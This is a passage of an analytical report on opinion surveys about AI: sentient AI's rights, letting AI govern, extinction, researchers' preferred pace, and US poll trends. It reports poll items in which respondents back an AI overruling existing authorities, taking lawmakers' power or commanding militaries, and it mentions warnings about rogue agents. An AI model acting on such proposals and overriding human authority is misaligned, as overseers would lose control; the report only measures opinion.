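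The drop from 71% for respect to 38% for legal rights makes sense, since respect requires little of people, while rights might stop an owner from switching a machine off. Dreksler and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked about a system that respondents were confident had subjective experience. Strong majorities said it should be accountable for its actions and behave honestly. More people agreed than disagreed that it should have the protection of the law or be cared for like a pet. Civil and political rights, such as voting, were among the least popular items. People were much less willing to protect the welfare of such systems than that of animals, and about as willing as they were to protect businesses.

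Many respondents would accept a future in which machines can feel and have duties and some protection, but little power. That arrangement may be unstable. If a machine can be blamed for breaking a rule, it is natural to ask whether it should have a say in the rules, as people have asked about other groups in that position.

Many respondents were also unsure whether sentient AI could exist. In the 2024 AIMS wave, 35% of the usual sample thought it was possible, 25% thought it wasn't and 40% were unsure. 17% believed it already existed. Those respondents might take a ban on developing sentient AI to mean shutting down current research, while others would take it to prohibit something hypothetical.

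### Letting AI govern

Tegmark's 2017 list of futures included several in which an AI rules. The closest thing to a vote on such a future is a poll sponsored by the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. Rasmussen Reports summarised the poll in *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*.

Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,496 likely US voters under 40 between 31 October and 2 November 2025 (*Toplines*, 2025). The firm first told respondents that advances in AI had led some people to suggest a more influential role for it, and that many Americans were unhappy with the effectiveness of government officials and politicians. It then asked whether, if AI continued to improve, they would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI make most public policy decisions.

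The 41% consists of 20% who strongly supported the proposal and 21% who somewhat supported it. A larger share, 49%, opposed it, including 34% who strongly opposed it, and 10% were unsure. A headline saying that young voters reject government by AI would have been equally accurate.

The introduction gave people only a reason to say yes. A balanced version might have added that voters can't remove an AI at the next election, or that a company would probably own it.

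The Washington Times (2025) quoted the question without its introduction. It also described the proposal as handing decisions to an AI "capable of running the government more efficiently", although respondents heard only that AI might continue to improve. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute told the paper that young voters overwhelmingly believe the current system is failing them. The question about lawmakers is poor evidence for that claim, because the pollster had just told respondents that many Americans were unhappy with the government.

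Support was almost as high for two more drastic proposals. Thirty-six percent of respondents supported letting an AI determine the rights of individuals and families, including free speech and religious practice, and 35% supported putting an AI in command of all the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths from war. In both cases, 56% were opposed. Such similar results for such different powers suggest that some respondents were expressing a general attitude to AI, or to politicians, although they may have thought each proposal through.

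Other pollsters have asked about AI's role in government in quite different ways:

| Survey | Respondents | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European survey, reported in 2019 | Europeans | AI making policy decisions instead of politicians | About 25% preferred it |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | AI having a role in decisions about how to govern the country | 60% opposed |
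| Rasmussen Reports, autumn 2025 | 1,496 likely US voters under 40 | AI controlling most public policy decisions | 41% supported, 49% opposed |
| Collective Intelligence Project, round nine | 1,103 people in 69 countries | Whether AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives | 36.6% agreed |

The Pew Research Center has the strongest sample because it recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random. In its survey, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 60% wanted AI to play no role in governing, as reported in Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025). These answers did not simply reflect a rejection of AI everywhere, since 74% of respondents said AI should play a role in forecasting the weather and 70% in detecting financial crime, while 66% said it should play none in judging whether two people could fall in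 love.

A "role" could be as modest as summarising letters from voters, so anyone who opposes giving AI a role should also oppose giving it most of the lawmakers' power. That means no more than about 40% of US adults could consistently support the proposal in the Rasmussen poll. Support among all adults is probably well below that, because many people who accept a minor role for AI would refuse to give it that much power. Rasmussen polled only people under 40, so its poll can't show whether young people support the idea more than older people do.

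The idea of AI replacing politicians had some support in Europe more than three years before ChatGPT was released. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported that a quarter of Europeans would prefer AI to make policy decisions instead of politicians. The article linked this to growing disillusionment with democracy. People who choose AI in such surveys may do so partly because they are unhappy with politicians, and this may also have been true of Rasmussen's respondents.

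The Collective Intelligence Project, which runs regular surveys called Global Dialogues, has published results that are hard to reconcile. Its review of the year, *Democracy and AI*, reports that 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* gives the same figure for the share who trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. For round nine, the project reported only 36.6% agreement that AI could make better decisions. Opinion might have changed between rounds, or the questions or the counting method might have differed. Until the project explains the gap, neither figure deserves much weight. Round nine also averaged 16 people per country, which is far too few to compare countries.

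Even the higher figure wouldn't show that people want an AI government, because someone can believe that another would do a job better and still not want to hand it over. Another question in the same review was closer to a measure of consent, and 28% thought that an AI should be able to overrule existing rules or authorities when its calculations point to a better result.

In these surveys, a sizeable minority was open to AI making political decisions, but in both American polls more people rejected the idea than supported it. The exact size of the minority is uncertain because each pollster asked about giving AI a different amount of power.

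### How bad would human extinction be?

Many arguments about superintelligence assume that human extinction would be far worse than any other disaster, because it would also end everything that later generations might have done. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether the public agrees. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, with three outcomes:

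- A: there is no catastrophe.
- B: a catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- C: a catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

Nearly everyone ranks A best and C worst. The researchers then asked which difference was greater, the one between A and B or the one between B and C. They counted a person as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if:

badness of C − badness of B > badness of B − badness of A

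If only deaths count, the gap between A and B is 80% of the population and the gap between B and C is 20%, so extinction is not uniquely bad. A person has to care about something besides the deaths to reach the opposite answer. Suppose someone also thinks that losing humanity's future would be as bad as F units, where one unit is the death of 1% of the people now alive, and assumes that the survivors of B would recover. The gap between B and C is then 20 + F. In this simple model, that gap exceeds 80 only if F is more than 60, which means that losing the whole future has to be worse than the deaths of 60% of the people alive today.

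The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the task and repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table shows what share of those who ranked A best and C worst found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Control: the three outcomes as above | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
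| Participants read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity, if it survives, has a very long and extremely good future | 77% | 67% |

The zebra and sterility versions tested whether the immediate deaths were dominating people's judgments. With no human victims, more people saw the end of a species as the larger loss, although the effect of the sterility version in the United States was too small to rule out chance. The reminder doubled the share in both countries, even though people already know that extinction leaves no human future. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people often fail to consider the long term unless prompted.

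The last version described a world without war, crime or depression, "better than today in every conceivable way". Participants in a separate American study expected the future to be only slightly better than the present. Their average forecast was 4.5 on a scale where 4 meant about as good as the present and 7 meant much better. Those who expected a better future also thought extinction was worse.

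The result also held among University of Oxford students, among whom the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 37% in the control version to 77% in the utopian one. The effect didn't depend on leaving out people who gave an unexpected ranking. Of all the British participants in each version, 19% found extinction uniquely bad in the control, 39% in the reminder and 67% in the utopia. Among people who had made reducing the risk of extinction their main cause, 86% found it uniquely bad even in the control version, although that group had only 28 people.

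What the prompts did to people's reasoning is less clear. The control version didn't mention whether humanity would recover after losing 80% of its population. If r is the chance of recovery, then B also costs (1 − r)F on average, and extinction is uniquely bad only when:

20 + rF > 80 + (1 − r)F, which means (2r − 1)F > 60

Someone who puts the chance of recovery at 50% or less cannot meet this condition, however much they value the future, because they think most of the future is already at stake in B. The researchers had lowered Parfit's figure for B from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible, but some participants may still have doubted it. Participants read in the reminder that recovery was possible, and in the utopian version that it would happen, so part of the rise from 23% to 77% may come from greater confidence in recovery. Researchers could measure that part with an extra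 control version that added only the assurance that humanity would recover.

The reminder also included instructions in bold type on what to think about, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. Random assignment still makes the comparison between versions far stronger evidence than a single poll question. The results for each version are less reliable than the differences between versions, because the British participants were recruited through Prolific.

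Both sides of the argument about superintelligence could use these results. If the future could be wonderful, extinction would destroy more, which is a reason for caution. But someone who thinks only superintelligence can produce such a future also has more to gain from building it. The experiments measured how bad people think extinction is, not how much risk of it they would accept for a better world.

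### Extinction compared with everyday problems

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) looked at what people would give up to prevent human extinction. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66% to 70% said that extinction within the next century would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither.

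When the researchers asked Americans about extinction by itself, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another American sample ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. People will call many issues the top priority when they don't have to rank them. Support for an AI ban similarly fell once voters could choose guardrails instead.

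Respondents were sharply divided over extinction, which the average rank doesn't show. The standard deviation of its rankings, a measure of how far answers lie from the average, was 2.7. It would have been 2.3 if people had spread their rankings evenly over the eight places, so many people must have put extinction near the top and many others near the bottom.

Low estimates of the risk explain some of this, but apparently not all. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and said it would have to be 30% to become the top priority. In a later experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants how likely the death of a city of one million people would have to be to become the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but didn't change how participants divided resources between extinction and problems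 such as healthcare. Their priorities may be fairly fixed, or they may put people who are suffering now ahead of people who don't yet exist.

### Future generations and space

The same study offers some direct evidence of concern for later generations. When participants rated reasons why extinction would be bad, the three they endorsed most strongly were failing in a duty to protect future generations, the loss of all human progress, and the pain of those who died. But this evidence comes from one list in a sample of 185 Americans. Participants could endorse the duty without giving anything up, and "future generations" could mean grandchildren or people living 10,000 years from now. A pollster could distinguish these meanings by asking how much tax people would pay to prevent the same disaster in 50, 500 and 5,000 years.

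Preferences about settling space are even harder to determine. Volunteers answered Tegmark's 2017 question about spreading life into the cosmos, and "life" could include machines. In the 2025 poll, 56% of Americans called space exploration and colonisation a good reason to develop superhuman AI, but that answer combines opinions about exploring space, living there, and whether either justifies building such AI. Someone who wants a city on Mars but thinks people can get there without superhuman AI would have had to call it a bad reason.

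## Do AI researchers want what the public wants?

AI researchers are more hopeful about AI than the public is, and less willing to rule out building particular kinds of it. The two groups are closer on which harms matter most and on whether companies need permission to train AI on other people's work. Pollsters have rarely asked both groups the same question, so most comparisons use surveys from different years or countries.

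### The pace researchers preferred in 2023

AI Impacts, the group that counted the American polls, also runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. It emails the survey to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 of them took part in October 2023. Most questions asked for forecasts, but one came close to asking what researchers wanted. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked what "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to assume "any change in speed affects all projects equally."

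| Preferred pace | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

In total, 38.4% preferred faster progress and 34.7% preferred slower progress. The 3.7-point lead may be due to chance. By the formula used above for the 2018 poll, it would exceed the margin of error only if at least about 2,050 researchers had answered, and most questions in the survey went to a smaller random subset. It is safer to say that researchers were divided, with no majority for either.

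The instruction about all projects removes a common objection to slowing down, which is that a rival company or country would pull ahead. A researcher who would oppose a slowdown by American companies alone could still choose "somewhat slower". Polls of the public have seldom included this condition. The Quinnipiac University Poll, for example, asked Americans what US companies should do.

"Current speed" is harder to interpret because the published question doesn't define it. It could mean the same amount of progress each year, or progress that keeps accelerating as it had been. Most respondents thought their own area of AI had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first. Some of the 26.9% may have wanted that acceleration to end, which is a fairly cautious position, while others may have wanted it to continue.

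There was also no option to stop, so a researcher who wanted a halt had to choose "much slower". If respondents answered consistently, at most 4.8% wanted a halt.

### More priority for safety research

Researchers agreed much more about safety research. Of the 1,329 who answered a question about it, 70% thought society should prioritize it more.

Grace and colleagues defined AI safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. Their examples included work on long-term existential risks, making algorithms easier for humans to interpret, and policy research on how to maximise AI's public benefits. Some respondents saw an extra example, about reducing bias in AI models, but it did not significantly change the answers. The definition was so broad that people with quite different worries could all ask for more safety research.

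A researcher can want both more safety research and faster AI. If 70% of researchers want more safety research and 38% want faster AI, at least 8% want both (70 + 38 − 100).

Other respondents read a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. A majority (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems, so the 70% figure doesn't show that researchers want to put this problem first.

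### Newer surveys of researchers

The 2023 results are three years old, and researchers' expectations were already changing quickly then. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier. People who expect such machines much sooner may well prefer a different pace of AI progress.

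AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 and summed up the results in the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. It called this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its 2023 survey had over a thousand more respondents.

More than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. Sandle (2026) reported the survey in November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, and it is the most recent evidence on how fast researchers want AI to be developed.

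That is well above the 34.7% who preferred slower progress in 2023, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the older question covered every kind of AI progress. Someone who wanted faster progress in reading medical scans and slower progress on frontier AI had to give one answer for both. Opinion has probably become more cautious, but the difference of 15 points or more is a poor measure of how much. The public also leaned towards slowing down in that autumn's CBS News poll.

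### The same statements for both groups

The fairest comparison between AI researchers and the public is on AI with subjective experience, because Dreksler and colleagues gave researchers and US adults the same statements. The table shows each group's average answer, where positive numbers mean agreement and negative numbers mean disagreement.

| Statement | Researchers | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
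| Developers should never build such AI | −0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Developers should actively try to avoid building it | −0.38 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Developers should actively try to build it | 0.06 | −0.35 | 0.41 |
| Developers should implement safeguards now | 0.79 | 1.43 | 0.64 |

For each question, 243 to 259 researchers and 352 to 378 members of the public responded. All four gaps are too large to be due to chance.

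The researchers rejected a permanent refusal to build such AI, but on average they were almost exactly neutral about building it. They mostly wanted to keep the option open, while the public leaned towards giving it up. Both groups wanted safeguards, though the public wanted them more.

Different beliefs about how close such AI is don't seem to explain the disagreement. When asked how likely it was that AI would have subjective experience by 2024, researchers gave an average of 12% and the public 16%, and that gap could easily be due to chance. Researchers may dislike prohibitions on research, or have a professional interest in avoiding them. They may also have been less worried about the consequences.

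These results are about machines that can feel, and a superintelligence might not be able to. A researcher who would allow machines that feel could still oppose superintelligence. Nobody has yet published a similar comparison of whether AI researchers and the public want superintelligence.

### Benefits and harms

A larger survey by a team at University College London (UCL) compared the two groups on more ordinary hopes and fears. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers surveyed in June and July 2024. They took some questions from 2023 polls of the British public.

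| Answer | AI researchers, 2024 | UK public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks | 87% | 57% |
| The risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

The researchers came from 92 countries, so nationality could account for part of these gaps. But O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between the answers of researchers based in Britain and those of the rest.

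O'Donovan and colleagues describe a study with similar results, in which Bao, Calice and Brossard sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. About 41% of the scientists saw both as high, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public. The scientists were more optimistic than the public, but many of them also thought the risks were serious.

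The gap also appears in opinions about much more capable AI. In the 2023 Expert Survey, 68% of researchers thought a good long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence was more likely than a bad one. In the Center for the Governance of AI's 2018 survey, more Americans expected such machines to be bad for humanity than good. The comparison is rough because the Americans picked a single answer, while the researchers divided 100% between five possible outcomes. The definition given to researchers was also more demanding, since it required machines to beat human workers at every task.

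Researchers and the British public were closer on harms. Given the same list of ways AI could make people's lives worse, both groups chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime as their top three. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social interaction. The shared ranking suggests that the two groups would want governments to start with similar problems, though it doesn't prove that they are equally concerned.

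Researchers and the British public also had similar views on training data. Among researchers, 47% of those in academic jobs and 43% of those in industry thought AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before training on their text or images. Among the public, 37% agreed, but 25% didn't know, compared with 5% of researchers. Among people who gave an opinion, support was about 49% for the public and between 45% and 49% for researchers.

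A majority of researchers thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting priorities for AI research, and two thirds thought the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the effects. When Bryson Gillette asked the American public about superhuman AI in 2025, they were also reluctant to leave decisions to companies. The questions were different, but neither group seems to want the industry to decide alone.

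### How many researchers worry most about extinction?

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into categories and put 3.4% under existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) were more common.

The UCL team discussed the result for a wider audience in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because respondents could name only their biggest worry, and those who named something else may still be concerned about existential threats.

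The answer also depends on how the team drew its categories. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these come to at most 12%, since some answers counted in more than one category. That is a small minority, but a bigger share than malicious use, the largest category. Grouping these worries with existential risk is debatable, since someone who wrote about keeping AI under control may not have been thinking of extinction.

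In the 2023 Expert Survey, the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. This is compatible with the UCL result, because someone can take a 5% chance of catastrophe seriously and still worry more about something that is already happening.

The 3.4% also does not show that researchers and the public disagree, because O'Donovan and colleagues had no comparable answers from the public. Americans, too, ranked extinction below most everyday issues in the experiments described earlier.

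About half of the researchers (51%) in the UCL survey thought AGI was inevitable, though the survey didn't define the term. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This complicates the idea that people who worry about existential risk want to slow down, although the worried researchers may well not have been the ones who wanted speed. Believing that powerful AI is coming seems to make some researchers worry and others want to develop it faster.

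### Who takes part in these surveys?

Most researchers invited to surveys like these don't respond. AI Impacts had 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses in 2023, a response rate of 15%. O'Donovan and colleagues reported a rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. Of the 99,516 people they invited, 5.3% finished, and they analysed answers from 4,260 (4.3%).

The two teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if their expertise gave them special insight into the future, and point out that the organisation focuses on existential risk. In reply, AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that the UCL survey had a lower response rate and excluded a fifth of its completed questionnaires. O'Donovan and colleagues did state their rule, which was to keep only completed surveys from people who had clicked to consent.

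Low response rates matter most if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. In a comment on Grace's summary of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly suspected that researchers who weren't concerned about AI risk had never opened the survey.

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, gave several replies in the *FAQ*:

- The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so few people could have known that the survey covered extinction. It also offered $50 to people who might otherwise have had little interest.
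- About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so hardly anyone left in protest at the later questions.
- Only 10.3% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, which puts a rough limit on how many came from the AI safety community.
- Among people who had given those effects little or very little thought, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for everyone.

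The last reply is the strongest, because people who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to take a survey to campaign about it. Together, the replies give good reason to think that worried volunteers didn't produce the 5% median.

They are much less reassuring about the preferred pace, where the two sides were less than four points apart. If the 10.3% with a particular interest had all wanted slower progress, removing them would leave 43% for faster progress and 27% for slower. If they had all wanted faster progress, the result would be 31% for faster and 39% for slower. Both cases are unrealistically extreme, but they show that a modest imbalance in who took part could determine which side was ahead. Neither side has a majority in either case, so the finding that researchers were divided depends less on who took part.

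In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link for explaining why. Only 12 people used it, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including campaigns to slow AI down. If many others declined for that reason, the survey would overstate support for slower progress, but 12 people are far too few to show whether they did.

### Researchers inside the leading companies

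People who publish papers may not be the ones building the most capable AI. In the UCL sample, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 American experts drawn from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and did not weight their answers because there are no definitive statistics on the profession. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, these experts were more optimistic than the public but, like the public, wanted more regulation.

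Where researchers work seems to affect some opinions more than others. In the UCL survey, researchers at companies were more likely than academics to think the public worries too much about AI's risks, but the two groups had similar views on training data.

Staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also expect much faster AI progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the company's staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. These are forecasts, but they affect what people mean when they answer questions about pace. For most of the staff, "current speed" would lead to Nobel-level AI within a few years, while many members of the public would be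 agreeing to much slower progress.

There is less evidence on what company researchers want. In August and September 2025, interviewers spoke to 25 leading researchers from universities and companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Several of their employers are trying to automate that research. A person could judge this work dangerous and still do it, perhaps because they expect others to do it anyway. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter in which 1,171 AI company employees asked for tools to slow the whole field together, uses similar reasoning.

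O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 77% put designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of pursuing AGI directly. The wording favoured that answer, since few people would object to acceptable risks. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, produced a scenario called "Tool AI". Most of the experts who helped to write it preferred AI that remains a tool under human direction. But they may have liked the idea before they took part, so their preference is weak evidence of what the profession as a whole wants.

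## How do answers differ between countries and groups, and have they changed?

In five American polls from 2026, between 59% and 71% of respondents said AI is developing too fast. Americans worry about AI more than they did in 2021, and Democrats now worry more than Republicans. Nearly all of this evidence is about AI in general, because pollsters have rarely asked the same question about superintelligence twice. There is much less evidence from other countries.

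### Is AI developing too fast?

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) covers 5,119 adults. YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,549 adult citizens for *The Economist* in early May and asked a similar question three weeks later. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults in late September, and Labow published the results on 8 October. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives figures from an earlier Fox News poll.

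| Poll | Interviews in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No view | Too fast, among people with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, in RealClearPolling | January | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| *Economist*/YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| *Economist*/YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
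| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

The apparent rise in worry until May and the easing afterward don't form a trend, because the pollsters asked different questions of different people. For example, AP-NORC asked about AI technology in the United States, and Fox News polled voters. Even between two YouGov polls three weeks apart, the figure fell by six points, and differences in the answer options probably explain much of that. In the first poll the three answers add up to 100%, so people apparently couldn't say they were unsure, while in the second about 12% took no position.

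The last column leaves out people with no view. Pew's 63% and AP-NORC's 64% are only a point apart, but among people with a view, Pew's figure is ten points higher. These figures don't justify claiming either that worry held steady between February and September or that it fell sharply.

### Questions that pollsters repeated

The best evidence of change comes from pollsters who asked the same question more than once. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports Pew's results since 2021, and *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) covers a yearly survey by Gallup and Bentley University. The table shows the share of Americans who gave the negative answer to each of four repeated questions.

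| Pollster | Negative answer | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| Bentley-Gallup | AI does more harm than good | – | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | – | – | 44% | 55% in March, 53% in September |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the country will be negative | – | – | – | 42% in February–March, 39% in June–July |

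Almost all of the rise in Pew's series came between 2022, when the figure was 38%, and 2023, the first full year that ChatGPT was available. Concern has barely changed since. Gallup's figure rose by eight points between 2025 and 2026, but that only returned it to its 2023 level. Quinnipiac first asked its question in April 2025, so nobody can tell whether its 11-point rise was also a return to an earlier level.

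Other pollsters did find a rise since 2023. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cited YouGov polling in which negative views of AI grew from 34% to just over 50% in three years. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) reported that the share of respondents choosing a statement about AI's significant risks over one about its tremendous potential rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026. Americans are clearly more negative about AI than they were at the start of the decade, but pollsters disagree about whether they have become more negative since 2023.

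The rows of the table aren't comparable. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, found more negative than positive answers in all five American surveys examined, which used probability samples, but the percentages depended heavily on whether people could choose a middle answer. In the Gallup survey, 52% said that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Quinnipiac reported no such answer, which probably explains why its "more harm" figure is so much higher.

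In Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% over four months. Unusually, 1,241 people took part in both surveys, and the rise was almost the same among them. Their views of AI's impact on the country hardly changed.

Annenberg also measured how consistently individuals answered. The correlation between people's two answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. A fair number of people must have changed their answers, even though the totals stayed steady. Answers about superintelligence, a much less familiar subject, are probably less stable.

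None of these series shows whether Americans want superintelligence more or less than they used to. The 2018 question about high-level machine intelligence, which split the public almost evenly, would be a good baseline if researchers asked it again with the same definition.

### Did the warnings of September 2026 change opinion?

The clearest comparison over time comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll. In September 2026, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, compared with 55% and 34% in March. AI was in the news that September because of warnings about rogue AI agents and calls from company leaders for slower development, but the warnings had no visible effect on these figures.

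That question may have been a poor way to detect a change, though. Someone newly alarmed about rogue agents could still expect AI to be useful for writing emails. Opinion could also have improved over the summer and worsened again in September.

YouGov has asked people how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In a 2023 poll of 20,810 adults, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% in November 2023, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*.

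By September 2026 it had probably risen well above that. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* put concern at 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives. But nearly two years separate the last two polls, so the increase could have come at any point between them. Another YouGov poll that September, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), also reported growing concern about AI. Neither September poll shows that the warnings were the cause.

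Reported fear of extinction also varies greatly with how strongly the question is worded. Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A few months earlier, YouGov asked about a much stronger claim, adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence. Only 22% agreed, and 50% disagreed. Many people seem to think a catastrophe is possible but not certain.

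When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI agents doing so on their own.

A later poll could help show whether September's news had a lasting effect. YouGov periodically asks whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative. In August 2025, 32% said positive (YouGov, 2025), and the next spring 31% said positive and 46% negative (YouGov, 2026). YouGov asked Americans again on 5 November (*Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?*, 2026). But the best test would be to interview the same people before and after a burst of news, as Annenberg did with data centres.

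### Human control and competition with China

AP-NORC asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Around half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

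People rated each goal separately, so they could have called everything important, but at least three in ten adults must have given a high rating to human control and not to competition with China (80% − 50%). President Trump has resisted a slowdown by arguing that China would gain an advantage, and these ratings suggest that this argument has limited appeal. They don't show what people would choose if they believed that keeping AI under control meant falling behind China.

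"Human control" is also ambiguous, like "humans" in Tegmark's question about who should be in charge. A superintelligence that obeyed its owners would satisfy some people, but perhaps not those who want a human to make every important decision.

### Democrats and Republicans

| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | YouGov, early May 2026 | 77% | 68% |
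| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, late May 2026 | 71% | 66% |
| More concerned than excited | Pew, June 2026, in Roser | 56% | 49% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% |

Democrats were more worried than Republicans on all of these questions, but in most cases a majority or near-majority of Republicans gave the same answer. Democrats and Republicans also gave similar ratings to keeping AI under human control in the AP-NORC poll.

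The gap between liberals and conservatives seems fairly new. In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. Since then, concern has grown by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives.

One likely reason is the change of president. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats told Pew they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under a Republican president, the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats. Some Democrats may be more worried about AI because they don't trust the people now in charge of regulating it. If so, the gap in worry between the parties could shrink or reverse under another president.

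### Young and old

Polls differ on whether younger people are more or less worried than older people, and the results vary with how pollsters recruit respondents. The table compares probability samples with YouGov's volunteer panel on two subjects.

| Answer | Poll | Type of sample | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative effect on them personally | Pew Research Center | Probability | 37% (under 30) | 28% (50 and over) |
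| AI will have a negative effect on them personally | YouGov | Opt-in panel | 32% (under 45) | 38% (45 and over) |
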